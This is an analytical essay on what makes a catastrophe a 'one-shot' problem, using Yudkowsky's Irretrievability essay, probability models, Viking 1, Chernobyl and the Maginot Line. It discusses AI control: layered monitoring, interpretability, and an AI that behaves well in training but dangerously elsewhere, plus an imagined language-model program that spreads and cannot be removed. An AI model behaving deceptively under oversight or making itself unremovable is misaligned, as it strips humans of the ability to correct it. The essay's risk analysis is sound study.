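# What makes a catastrophe a one-shot or first-try problem

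## Why irreversibility does not settle the question

A one-shot problem, or first-try problem, is one that people must get right on the first attempt because failure would rule out a second. Writers on catastrophic risk use the term for dangers that could end human civilisation or the human species, and now most often for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The idea also applies to a space probe, which nobody can visit for repairs, or to a war that a country fights for its survival. An "attempt" here means any action or project that can succeed or fail at averting a catastrophe, or at not causing one, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid or the launch of a new technology that might turn out deadly.

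Most human skill comes from trial and error. An engineer whose toaster burns the bread builds another toaster, and a programmer whose code crashes rewrites the line and runs it again. This works only if whoever makes the error survives it with enough left to try again. After extinction, nobody remains to learn from the error. If that were enough to make a risk one-shot, every risk of extinction would be one-shot, and the term would add nothing to the word "extinction". But people who use the term clearly mean to distinguish some dangers from others, so either they are confused or they have something in mind besides irreversibility.

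### Existential catastrophe and trial and error

The gravest class of risks is usually called "existential", a name that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but its victims can recover or find a way to live with the damage. A terminal risk kills its victims or permanently cripples their chance of the life they hoped for. Together, scope and intensity give six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and their bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's "Existential Risk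 Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) kept both halves of this definition but reworded them as premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, which in human terms is either the extinction of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become.

This definition requires permanence but not speed. A disaster from which humanity later recovers is not existential, however many people it kills, which is why Bostrom put even a world war fought with conventional weapons among the endurable risks. His 2002 list includes both "bangs", which are relatively sudden disasters, and "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things it values. Calling a risk existential therefore means that the outcome could not be undone, but it does not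 specify how fast the outcome would come or how many chances people would have to stop it.

Bostrom then argued that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. Humans learned to cope with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics, and industrial accidents such as those at Chernobyl and Bhopal because such disasters happened many times and left survivors who changed their habits. With existential risks there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", he wrote, so people cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from the experience. They have to foresee threats that have never materialised and bear the costs of prevention in advance.

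Bostrom's remark makes every existential risk a one-shot problem only if "error" means the catastrophe itself. In that sense he is right, almost trivially. But an error can also be a failed measure against the catastrophe, such as a treaty that collapses or a telescope survey that misses half the asteroids it should have found. People survive those errors and can do better the next time.

Bostrom's example of the first man-made existential risk shows the difference between the two readings. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the risk as real given what was known at the time. The test could also have failed because the bomb did not go off. The builders would then have built another bomb, probably having learned something from the error. If the atmosphere had ignited,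 nobody would have been left to learn from the failure or try again.

### From "first critical try" to "irretrievability"

In AI safety, the idea is best known by the phrase "first critical try", used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for some two decades that advanced AI is likely to be lethal. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the whole range of human abilities. In the third item on the list, he wrote that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try at operating an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a misaligned system would kill everyone. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue aims that its makers can live with.

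He granted in the same passage that people can gather all sorts of information beforehand from weaker systems. But once they run the powerful ones, they cannot correct their beliefs after a sufficiently catastrophic error. To show how much of the difficulty he thought came from this, he imagined that humanity could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything. Within a century or so, he argued, it would find out which bright ideas actually worked. He also treated a shortage of attempts and a shortage of time as separate problems, and said that either one alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, even with unlimited amounts of the other.

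Some people understood the phrase differently from how Yudkowsky meant it, or thought he used it inconsistently. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky switched between claiming that people must succeed on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments before it. Sam Marks, another researcher, thought the phrase understated the value of trial and error in non-critical attempts. How much people can learn from earlier attempts is a separate question, and the dispute over it has tended to distract from what the phrase means.

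Yudkowsky returned to the phrase on 4 May 2026 in the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He suggested "the Irretrievability Problem" as a name that opponents might find harder to misunderstand. The essay uses examples rather than a formal definition, and attaches a "curse" to each, after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. The Viking 1 lander on Mars suffered from inaccessibility. The Mars Observer, a custom-built probe that fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, suffered from novelty. France, which relied on the fortifications of the Maginot Line and fell to Germany in 1940, suffered from ruin, a term he takes from "gambler's ruin", the fate of a gambler who keeps staking everything until nothing is left to bet. The essay also names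 rapidity as a curse.

These are different properties. A probe can be new but still within reach, and a gambler can go broke at a game he has played for years. The essay uses one label for these properties, which led one reader to ask which of them it stands for.

### The redundancy objection

The reader, whom another participant calls Matthew, asked anyone who agreed with *Irretrievability* whether there is any extinction problem that humanity gets more than one shot at solving. He gave three cases to test the answer.

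- A giant asteroid is heading for Earth and will arrive very soon. If people fail to deflect it, everyone dies.
- Global warming goes on for a very, very long time, until the heat makes agriculture impossible and everyone starves.
- Somebody genetically engineers humans to be much more intelligent than ordinary people and by accident makes them psychopaths as well. They coordinate a genocide.

He expected most people to call the asteroid a classic one-shot scenario and was unsure what they would say about the others. He then considers two meanings of "one-shot" and finds a problem with each. If it means that people must solve the problem on the first attempt, someone has to decide what counts as the first. If deflecting a small asteroid counts, the large one is no longer a first attempt, which seems wrong, and by the same reasoning humanity's first attempt at surviving AI might have been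 GPT-2, a 2019 language model. If "one-shot" means that the outcome is irreversible, it applies to basically every extinction scenario, so calling AI a one-shot extinction problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction problem.

The second half of this is hard to fault as a point about information. A listener learns something from a description only if it might have been false. In the standard measure, learning that a statement is true conveys −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the listener gave it beforehand. A listener who knows that a disaster would be an extinction already gives "and nobody could undo it" a probability of one, so hearing it conveys zero bits. The words may still be useful as a reminder, since people do forget that extinction is final, but they don't distinguish one kind of extinction problem from another.

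Matthew did not claim that the term was empty, but he asked what else it could mean and named six candidates without defining them. *Suddenness* would presumably mean that little time passes between the first clear sign of trouble and the end. A *discrete phase transition* is a jump from one state to another at some threshold, as when water freezes. *Uniqueness* would mean that nothing relevantly like the problem has come up before. *Simultaneity* is the least clear; perhaps it means that everything has to work, or that everything fails, at the same moment. *Extreme difficulty* is self-explanatory. A problem is *adversarial* if something intelligent works against the people trying to solve it. Any of these could be true of one extinction risk and false of another, so any of them could in principle give the term some content, though this doesn't settle whether one of them should.

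The replies give some evidence about how people already use the term. One commenter agreed that the asteroid was one-shot. The same commenter thought warming would hardly kill everyone, though a runaway release of methane from ice-like deposits would be impossible to recover from. This commenter added that the engineered humans could also be one-shot, but in a much easier problem than AI. A second commenter held that warming clearly allows many attempts, since people can combine clean energy, carbon capture and fuel taxes, and guessed that the asteroid would allow several as well. A third saw the asteroid and warming as cases of running out of time, and thought only the engineered humans involved an attempt that could itself prevent further ones.

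None of these readers thought extinction could be reversed. If they had used "one-shot" to mean "irreversible", they would all have said yes to all three cases. Instead they distinguished between the cases, so they were using some other criterion. The sample is small and self-selected, a handful of readers responding to one essay, and they disagreed even about the asteroid, which was supposed to be the easy case. Their answers are evidence against treating the two words as synonyms, but they don't establish what "one-shot" means instead.

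### What exactly is irreversible?

One respondent agreed that extinction itself is irreversible, but added that people can intervene in any given threat in various ways, and that only some interventions have effects that nobody can undo if they fail. This distinguishes the final outcome from the effects of a failed attempt, which people had confused by calling both "irreversible". The decision to begin should also be kept separate, because people often mean that when they say there is no going back.

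In Yudkowsky's account of Viking 1, all three kinds of irreversibility appear at different dates. After the rocket left Earth in August 1975, no technician could reach the lander again, so the decision to begin could not be reversed. But the engineers had built the lander to accept software updates by radio, and it worked on the surface of Mars for six years. On 11 November 1982 the controllers sent an update meant to spare the ageing battery. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. This failed attempt had an irreversible effect, and a particularly damaging one because it removed the means of repair. The final outcome was the permanent loss of the lander. Until that update, the launch had been irreversible for seven years, but the engineers could still correct the lander's software.

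The three test cases come apart along the same lines. In all of them the outcome is irreversible by construction. The effects of a failed attempt differ a good deal:

- With the asteroid, a rocket that misses leaves the rock on its old path, and a second rocket can follow if there is time. One commenter noted an exception. A failed mission might break the asteroid into a great many medium-sized pieces, still deadly when taken together and now impossible to deflect.
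- With warming, a government can repeal a fuel tax that does not work and pass a different law. Some forms of geo-engineering, which means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, might have effects that nobody could reverse, but the same commenter thought these the exception.
- With the engineered humans it depends on scale. One engineered person is probably not beyond correction. A whole engineered generation would vote, rise to positions of leadership and direct the next round of engineering, and would probably want later generations to resemble itself. The mistake would have a hand in deciding whether anyone corrected it.

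The decision to begin can be irreversible even when no disaster is in prospect. No modern society could give up electricity or the internet, and AI systems will probably be as hard to withdraw if they come into equally wide use. Yet societies that could not have abandoned electricity kept finding and fixing faults in it for decades. People can also begin a dangerous project while they are still free to stop, and lose that freedom only later. Two commenters under *Irretrievability* argued about this as "abortability". One held that an attempt is not critical if people can still call it off. The other thought the last moment for calling it off was a separate matter, because there are three possible results: people stop in time, they go through with it and succeed, or they go through with it and fail permanently. On either view, a project often gets beyond control only some time after it starts.

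### Irreversibility by degrees

Any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows one way, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Irreversibility* (2010). He was writing about law and regulation, where statements of the precautionary principle often appeal to irreversible harm without defining it clearly. He described two ways to define it. One ties irreversibility to the value of staying flexible while the future is uncertain. The other ties it to losses that are different in kind from ordinary ones, or even unique. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein called a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or when whatever can be done is not enough. How far a remedy falls short is a matter of degree, and economists have a way of measuring it.

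Economists' work on flexibility goes back to two papers of 1974. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility", Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a natural area that can't be restored afterwards, knowing that better information about its worth will arrive later. Claude Henry studied the same kind of decision in "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty". They found that even a planner with no aversion to risk should be slower to develop than a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, because leaving the area intact preserves the choice to develop it later, and that choice has a value of its own, called option value.

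Suppose a town can dam a valley and gain 100 million, net of construction costs. The town is unsure what the undammed valley is worth. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is worth 20 million and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth 180 million, for an average of 84 million. Building at once therefore gains the town 16 million on average. Now suppose that a one-year survey would reveal the true value, and that a year's delay would add 10 million to the price of the dam. If the valley turns out to be worth 20 million, the town builds and gains 70 million. If it turns out to be worth 180 million, the town does not build and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is 0.6 × 70, or 42 million, which is 26 million more than from building at once. Without the survey, waiting would reduce the average gain to 6 million, so the advantage of delay comes entirely from what the town learns.

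So far the dam is permanent. Suppose instead that the town could build at once and, on discovering that the valley was worth 180 million, take the dam down again and restore the valley completely, at a total loss that includes the wasted construction. The average results, in millions, would be these:

| Loss from building and then removing the dam | Build at once | Wait for the survey |
|---|---|---|
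| 5 | 46 | 42 |
| 15 | 42 | 42 |
| 40 | 32 | 42 |
| 80 or more | 16 | 42 |

If removing the dam is cheap, the town should build now and learn from the result, which is ordinary trial and error. If removal costs 15 million, building now and waiting are equally good. Above that, waiting is better. Above 80 million, the town would rather keep a dam it regrets than pay to remove it, so the dam is permanent in practice, although an engineer could still take it down. Irreversibility here is a matter of how much removal costs, which can be any amount from zero upwards.

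The example also shows why the outcome does not distinguish one extinction risk from another. No sum of money can bring back an extinct species, so every extinction belongs beyond the last row, but the cost of undoing a failed attempt can fall anywhere in the table. A commenter under the essay argued for the word "irreversibility" for roughly this reason. The founder of a failed company may start again, but with less capital and a worse reputation among investors. France could mount a resistance after the Germans had crossed its border, but driving them out was harder than keeping them out would have been. In both cases people can try again, but each failure makes the next attempt harder and may eventually make it impossible.

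Option value must be applied to catastrophes with care, because delay can remove choices as well as preserve them. A town that puts off flooding its valley for a year still has the valley, but a world that puts off its response to an approaching asteroid has lost a year in which it could have launched a mission. Putting off emissions cuts adds gases to the air that may stay there for centuries. The size of the possible loss is a separate consideration. Many treaties and statutes mention irreversible and catastrophic risks together, but Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed a different principle for each. When regulators do not know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm, he proposed that they buy an "option" to prevent it later. For catastrophic harms, he proposed special precautions against the worst case. Flooding one valley is irreversible but not a catastrophe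 for mankind. Extinction is both, which may be partly why people so easily mistake its finality for what makes it one-shot.

Calling the outcome irreversible adds nothing to the word "extinction". Calling the decision to begin irreversible does add something, since only some extinction problems involve such a decision, but we can infer little from it about how many errors people can survive once they have begun. The irreversibility of a failed attempt's effects is more useful. It separates the rocket that misses the asteroid from the rocket that shatters it, and the single engineered person from the engineered generation, although all four belong to stories that could end in extinction. Even this sense is too broad, because a rocket that misses has burned its fuel for good, yet the next one can still fly. The number of remaining attempts depends on whether the failure destroys something that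 the next attempt would need, such as time, an intact asteroid, or people alive to make it.

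## Attempts whose failure rules out another attempt

A commenter under *Irretrievability* proposed calling a try "critical" if the act of trying is likely to prevent further tries. The commenter compared two plans for stopping the same asteroid, which would cause extinction if nobody stopped it. If people launch a rocket and it misses, another rocket can still hit the asteroid. If they instead build a shield close to the Earth, then however fast they build it, they can't see whether it holds until the asteroid arrives. By then there is no time to build another, so only the shield counts as a critical try.

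An attempt is critical if its failure would probably make any further attempt impossible. The definition is conditional on failure because an attempt that rarely fails is unlikely to prevent later ones, even if a failure would be final. For example, a parachutist who jumps without a reserve will almost certainly land safely, but if the canopy does not open, there will be no second jump. Let *q* be the chance that a failure, if it happens, is final. A critical attempt has a high *q* (above one half, if a threshold is needed), whether or not failure itself is likely.

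### Unacceptable or final

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, defined the term differently in the discussion under *Irretrievability*. He calls a try critical if its failure is "already unacceptable". His examples are France, which could not accept being conquered, and an inventor whose invention explodes and kills them. Failure in these examples is final or close to it, so the two definitions agree on them, as they do on extinction, which is both unacceptable and final.

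They disagree about the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. Almost anyone would call it unacceptable, so running the reactor was a critical attempt by Kokotajlo's definition. But the Soviet nuclear industry survived the failure and could try again. According to another commenter, specialists had calculated beforehand how a reactor of this type could explode, but the industry had judged the technical fix too expensive for such a risk. It adopted the fix after 1986.

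A failure can also be final but tolerable. Viking 1's main mission ended in November 1976, according to NASA. Six years later, a software error permanently cut off contact with the lander, but NASA lost an old machine that had already done what it was sent to do.

Finality is a better criterion here than Kokotajlo's definition because it is what stops trial and error from working. The original worry was that people cannot learn from an error that leaves nobody to learn. People did learn from Chernobyl, though it did dreadful harm. Kokotajlo's definition also depends on what people consider acceptable, so two people who agree on every fact about an attempt may disagree about whether it was critical. The definition is probably still the better guide to how careful people should be, since a reactor accident harms the people living nearby even if engineers improve the next reactor.

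### What a second attempt is worth

How much difference does finality make? Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that a failure is final with probability *q*. After any other failure people try again, as often as they like, under the same conditions and without having learned anything. Call their chance of eventual success *S*. They may succeed at once, with probability *p*. Or they may fail harmlessly, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and then they are back where they started, with the same chance *S* as before. So

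*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*,

and solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The denominator is the chance that any one attempt settles the matter, for good or ill. Harmless failures drop out of the result. Some values:

| Chance of success per attempt | Every failure is final | 1 failure in 10 is final | 1 failure in 100 is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
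| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The people in the second row fail nine times out of ten in all three columns. Their project has a 10 per cent chance of success if every failure is final, but a 92 per cent chance if only one failure in a hundred is. To do as well with a single attempt, they would have to raise their success rate to 92 per cent, which in most fields would take a major breakthrough.

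The table assumes that engineers don't learn from failure, which understates their chance of success, and that they have unlimited attempts, which overstates it. If every failure they survived added ten percentage points to the next attempt's chance of success, the 53 per cent in the table would become 77 per cent. The people with the 92 per cent chance need about nine attempts on average, and with time for only three their chance drops to 27 per cent. The deadline alone causes this drop, since *q* is unchanged.

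The formula also leaves out any critical attempts that follow the first success. Kokotajlo expects several in the development of AI, because each generation of systems will help to build the next. If two such attempts each have an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is five in nine. Another commenter pointed out that in an endless series of attempts, it is not enough for the risk to keep falling. If the risk of final failure is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance of surviving *N* attempts is 1/(*N* + 1), which approaches zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half. To keep the chance of survival from approaching zero, the risks must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

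### When the repair itself fails

Engineers who cannot reach a machine usually try to lower *q* by building in a way to repair it, such as the radio link that carried new software to Viking 1. But a repair is another attempt, and its failure may also be final. NASA's records show how the margin for error on Viking 1 shrank for years before engineers sent the fatal update.

The fullest of these accounts is Mudgway's *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983), a report of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme for NASA. In August 1980 controllers switched off the last working Viking orbiter, which left the lander without a relay, so it exchanged signals directly with stations on Earth. (Yudkowsky writes that the antenna lost its aim at "the orbiter", but no orbiter was working in 1982.) One of the lander's two receivers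 also failed. The other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, which has to point at the Earth to work. From then on both sending and receiving depended on the program that steered this antenna. The engineers had written the program to remain valid through 1994, and JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980) still gave December 1994 as the end of the lander's programmed life.

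The batteries were wearing out sooner. By January 1982 three of the four had lost much of their capacity. Controllers restored some of it by discharging them deeply, but in one case 80 per cent of the gain was gone four months later. Leaving the batteries alone was also risky. JPL's *Viking Lander 2 Mission Concluded* traces the end of the twin lander to a loss of battery power. After battery specialists reviewed the problem in August 1982, controllers sent the lander instructions for a new routine with less frequent charging, deeper discharges and shorter recharges. Mudgway reports that after one of these transmissions the ground stations could no longer detect a signal.

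NASA dates the loss to 11 November 1982 and blames a faulty command from Earth. Yudkowsky says more specifically that the update overwrote the antenna-pointing software. This fits Mudgway's description of the radio system, in which communication in both directions depended on that software. For four months engineers sent commands to switch on the transmitter, recharge the batteries and turn the antenna. By April 1983, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), their remaining hope was a program inside the lander that would start a transmission without any command. They planned to listen for it on 5 May, but nobody ever regained contact.

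Mudgway counts 72 earlier sessions scheduled to collect data from the lander between 1980 and October 1982. Seven went badly, and another session followed each of the seven. An estimate of *q* from those figures alone would have been close to zero. But none of those failures had affected the antenna program. For an error that damaged the program, *q* was close to one, and losing more weather reports could not have revealed that.

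A reader of *Irretrievability* objected that Viking 1 is a poor example, because somebody on Earth made the mistake and more diligence would have prevented it. The reader is probably right about the mistake. By that stage staff entered the commands by hand, which Mudgway calls very susceptible to human error when the sequence was long, though he adds that they seldom made one. But whether people could have avoided an error is a question about *p*, while *q* depends on what they have left to correct it with once they have made it. The Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 probe to a typing error in a single line of code, according to Green's *Phobos 1 lost*. The error shut down the system that kept the antenna pointing at the Earth, so it could not be corrected either.

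### Attempts that people can call off

The two commenters who argued about "abortability" agreed that an attempt is not fully critical while people can still call it off. They disagreed about whether this is a separate property or already part of what "critical" means. If criticality is measured by *q*, it is already part, because *q* is lower when people are more likely to call off a failing attempt. If somebody notices the fault and stops a failing attempt in time nine times out of ten, and the attempt otherwise ends in disaster, then *q* is 0.1, and an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success belongs in the middle column of the table. An attempt that people would be certain to stop has a *q* of zero and is not critical, but one that they could stop and probably would not is still critical, even if emergency procedures provide for stopping it.

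People who could stop before a disaster may still not do so. The manuals at Chernobyl strictly forbade operators to let the reactor get near the state in which it exploded. To know how near it was, they needed a figure called the operative reactivity margin, but the commenter who described the earlier warnings says that the control system did not display it. A computer in a separate building had to calculate it, so the operators had no easy way to see when the rule applied.

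Seeing the danger may not be enough either. Kokotajlo puts much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because it could turn "a critical failure into just a regular failure" by catching the trouble early. Someone replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. Interpretability would lower *q* only in a company willing to act on what it found.

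Something can be unstoppable without being critical. One of the two commenters imagined a program, built on a language model, that spreads like a computer virus and remains permanently on a great many machines. Nobody could remove it without searching nearly every large computer in the world. It would be a lasting and perhaps serious nuisance, but people would survive and could still try other things. An attempt becomes critical when it passes the last moment at which people would stop it *and* its failure from then on would rule out another attempt. The first atomic bomb test, if it was ever critical, became so only when someone set off the bomb.

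### Backups that fail together

Instead of trying again after a failure, people can set up several protections at once, so that disaster happens only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares a single protection that fails one time in a hundred with ten protections that each fail one time in ten. The single protection leaves a risk of 0.01. If the ten fail independently, the risk that all of them fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. But if whatever defeats one of them defeats them all, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single protection.

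Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a shared cause has a 1 per cent chance of defeating all ten protections, which are otherwise independent. The total risk is then about 1 per cent, a hundred million times the independent figure, and an eleventh protection of the same sort would hardly change it. Viking 1 had four batteries, but three of them aged together. It also had two receivers, but after the first failed, the second depended on the antenna program.

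Asteroid missions could have the same weakness. One commenter guessed that if the world could send one mission, it could send several, but added that they might share a hidden flaw. If one company launched them all, a saboteur inside it could ruin every one.

Another commenter noted that parallel attempts do not always help, even when they are independent. They help against an asteroid because only one mission has to succeed, and three missions with an even chance each will all fail only one time in eight. But if three groups are each building something that could kill everyone, all three have to turn out safe, which at even chances happens only one time in eight. The commenter thought that with superintelligence the fastest project would decide the outcome, in which case the slower ones would make no difference.

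Kokotajlo suggests using layers of monitoring and redundancy to make a critical attempt in AI uncritical. Dung and Mai give some reason to doubt that the layers now available are independent enough. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven general conditions that might make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and letting a weaker supervisor train a stronger system are among the techniques that burden developers least, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system learns to behave well in training but behaves dangerously elsewhere. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than a count of actual failures, so it can't show how strongly the failures would be correlated, but it is a good reason not to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

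### When the mistake helps to choose the next attempt

A failure that rules out another attempt usually removes something that attempt would need, such as a radio link or the time to build another shield. Heritable human modification, which means changing genes that people pass on to their children, could instead rule out a second attempt by leaving people unwilling to correct the mistake, even if they still had the laboratories to do it.

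Suppose parents choose genes for high intelligence, and the same changes accidentally make the children docile, aggressive, or callous. Nobody can be sure of the result until the children grow up, some twenty years later, and by then they are helping to direct the programme. If they are a quarter of all adults and three times as likely as other adults to hold the posts that direct it, they fill half of those posts.

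How final the failure is depends on what went wrong. Engineered people with weak hearts would be motivated to correct the error in their children, and unusually well equipped to do so. But docile people might see nothing wrong with docility, and callous people might think everyone else was sentimental. In those cases the error weakens the motive to correct it, and *q* rises with the share of the population that carries the error. One commenter mentioned another route, in which altered genes used on a mass scale mix into the general gene pool. The change would then be too widespread to remove, even if nobody defended it.

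Schooling also shapes the people who will make the next generation's decisions, and nobody calls it a critical attempt, but schools teach different things and pupils rebel. A genetic change could be more uniform and harder for children to reject. Even so, the process would take decades, unmodified people could object in the meantime, and the engineered people would presumably disagree among themselves. The commenter who proposed the definition of a critical try thought that it covered this case, but that a middling outcome was more likely here than with superintelligence. That seems fair, since a mass programme could be critical, though less sharply so than a shield against an asteroid.

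### Critical, dangerous and difficult

A philosopher who has written about "first critical tries" uses two examples to show that the phrase alone should not frighten anyone. The first is a sip from a bottle of water, which is a critical try in a way, because if the bottle contains a deadly poison, the drinker will not learn from the mistake. The second is a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could repeat it with better precautions. But if all the evidence indicates that it could not cause such an eruption, the scientist may reasonably go ahead.

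In both examples *q* is as high as it can be and the chance of failure is tiny. The danger of an attempt depends on the product of the two, (1 − *p*)*q*, and on how bad the failure would be. Calling an attempt critical describes only one of these factors. Anyone who argues that a critical attempt is dangerous must also show that failure is reasonably likely.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about war in the discussion under *Irretrievability*. In 1940 the attacker, like the defender, had one chance, and Germany's plan worked. A country at war only has to blunder less than its enemy, so its chances may be about even, but in space travel, vacuum, vibration and radiation can defeat everyone who tries. Byrnes therefore treats the difficulty of a problem as separate from the difference between safe tests and the real thing. A single contest can even help the weaker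 side, because a player who wins 60 per cent of games wins about 68 per cent of best-of-five matches.

Extreme difficulty therefore fails as a criterion for a "one-shot" problem. An attempt can be critical and very easy, as with the sip of water. A problem can also be extremely difficult without being critical. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, but no failure prevented another attempt. In the table, two groups have a 50 per cent chance of eventually succeeding. People in the first group fail 99 times out of 100 but can nearly always try again, while those in the second get a single toss of a coin. Only the second group has a one-shot problem in any ordinary sense.

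Criticality does make things difficult in a looser sense. A project that would be easy with a hundred attempts may be nearly hopeless with one, which is what Yudkowsky means when he says that having only one try makes life and war harder. But because this difficulty is a result of criticality, it cannot also define criticality.

### Final for whom?

NASA lost Viking 1 permanently but went on to put other machines on Mars. Yudkowsky similarly says that Mars Observer was a one-shot project for a manager or scientist who had staked part of a career on it, but not for humanity. Whether a failure is final therefore depends on who would make the next attempt. An inventor killed by an explosion cannot try again, but a colleague may read the inventor's notes and build a safer version. A failure rules out another attempt by anyone only if it kills or disempowers everyone.

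Whether a failure rules out another attempt depends partly on the goal. One reader of *Irretrievability* wondered whether every problem might be one-shot in some way, since even a botched shoe uses up material and time that can't be recovered. The failure is final if the goal was to make a shoe from that particular piece of leather, but if any shoe would do, the shoemaker can cut another piece and try again.

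## Where one attempt ends and the next begins

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky uses a shoe company to show that a project may give people only one chance even when most of the work inside it gives them many. Designers can keep making athletic shoes until one is good, but an ordinary start-up gets one chance to become a successful shoe company, because eventually its funders run out of money or its key employees run out of hope. He grants that a billionaire founder with infinite patience would be an exception. The number of attempts therefore depends on whether somebody counts shoes or companies, and anyone who calls a problem "one-shot" needs a reason for counting as they do.

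### Losing battles and losing the war

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance in a war with Germany. The official argues that French and German soldiers will clash many times, and that France will not fall when its first soldier is killed. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole has a property because its parts have it. A country can survive almost any single clash and still lose the war. Likewise, the engineers of Mars Observer no doubt corrected various errors before they lost the probe.

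Suppose a country fights ten battles and has a 30 per cent chance of losing each one. It can survive one or two defeats, but three will lose it the war. No defeat is fatal by itself, yet the country has a 62 per cent chance of losing the war.

Still, repeated attempts inside a project do improve its chances. Suppose a start-up can afford four shoe designs, and each has a one-in-four chance of selling well enough to keep the company alive. The company then has a 68 per cent chance of surviving, against 25 per cent if it could afford only one design. All four designs are part of a single attempt at founding a company. Similarly, an army that learns from its skirmishes is more likely to win the war, though the imaginary official is wrong to count every skirmish as another chance at it.

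### What France built, and May 1940

The official comes from Yudkowsky's main historical example, the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that he says France began to build in 1929. According to the historian Kevin Passmore in *What Was The Maginot Line?*, laws of January 1930 and July 1934 paid for nineteen large artillery forts, thirty-two smaller infantry forts and numerous gun positions and shelters. The largest fort, Hackenberg, had a crew of about a thousand and galleries up to 96 metres underground, with a power plant, an infirmary and a railway.

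The main forts ran from a point opposite Luxembourg to the Rhine. Yudkowsky describes fortifications along most of France's borders, but this overstates their extent, since in the north the French fortified only a few key points. According to Small Wars Journal, the French left this gap because they did not want to offend their ally Belgium by building massive works along its border, and because both countries believed no army could get through the Ardennes, the forest that covers much of southern Belgium and Luxembourg.

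The French plan for the Ardennes relied on the forest, the river Meuse and some light fortifications to delay an attack until reinforcements arrived. Yudkowsky writes that the French thought the Germans would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week. Some war games suggested that a German attack by this route might succeed, but the high command ignored them.

On 10 May 1940 German forces crossed the borders of Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, sent his best troops into central Belgium and the Netherlands to meet what he took to be the main attack, but the main attack came through the Ardennes. On 13 May, the earliest date in the French estimate, German infantry crossed the Meuse at Dinant, Monthermé and Sedan. Passmore thinks France had arguably lost the battle within another day. German tanks drove on to the Channel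 and encircled the Allied armies in Belgium, and 338,000 troops escaped from Dunkirk by sea. The Germans then broke through a new French line on the Somme and Aisne, and in mid-June a new government under Marshal Philippe Pétain sued for peace.

### Did the Maginot Line fail?

A commenter under the essay objected that Yudkowsky had repeated a popular misunderstanding. The commenter, who claimed no expertise and relied on the historian Bret Devereaux among others, argued that France never intended the Line alone to stop Germany. French planners dreaded another war of attrition like 1914–18. They wanted the Germans to concentrate their forces in one direction so that the French army could meet them in a single decisive battle, preferably in Belgium. On this view, the Line worked as intended, but the French army lost the battle.

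Historians largely agree with the commenter about the purpose of the Maginot Line. Forts can block some lines of attack and so steer an enemy towards others, and Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, gives French fortress-building before both world wars as an example. An excerpt in the Maxwell School's *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France’s Maginot Line* (2025) makes the same point, and Aspects of History's *Defending The Line* credits the forts with sealing the German border and forcing the enemy onto the riskier route through Belgium. According to The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, a review of Passmore's book, even the leaders of the regime that followed France's defeat never blamed the Line for it.

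This refutes the idea that France hid behind a wall and the Germans walked round it. *Irretrievability* comes close to that idea when it jokes that France, given a second try, would have extended the Line to cover the Ardennes. But the argument about one-shot problems depends on the failure of the French war plan, not of the wall, and on France having no chance to go back and choose another plan. The commenter did not think the correction refuted that argument. If the planners really wanted one decisive battle, they made the war more of a one-shot problem than it had to be, because a war of attrition, though it kills enormous numbers of soldiers, gives generals years to notice their mistakes.

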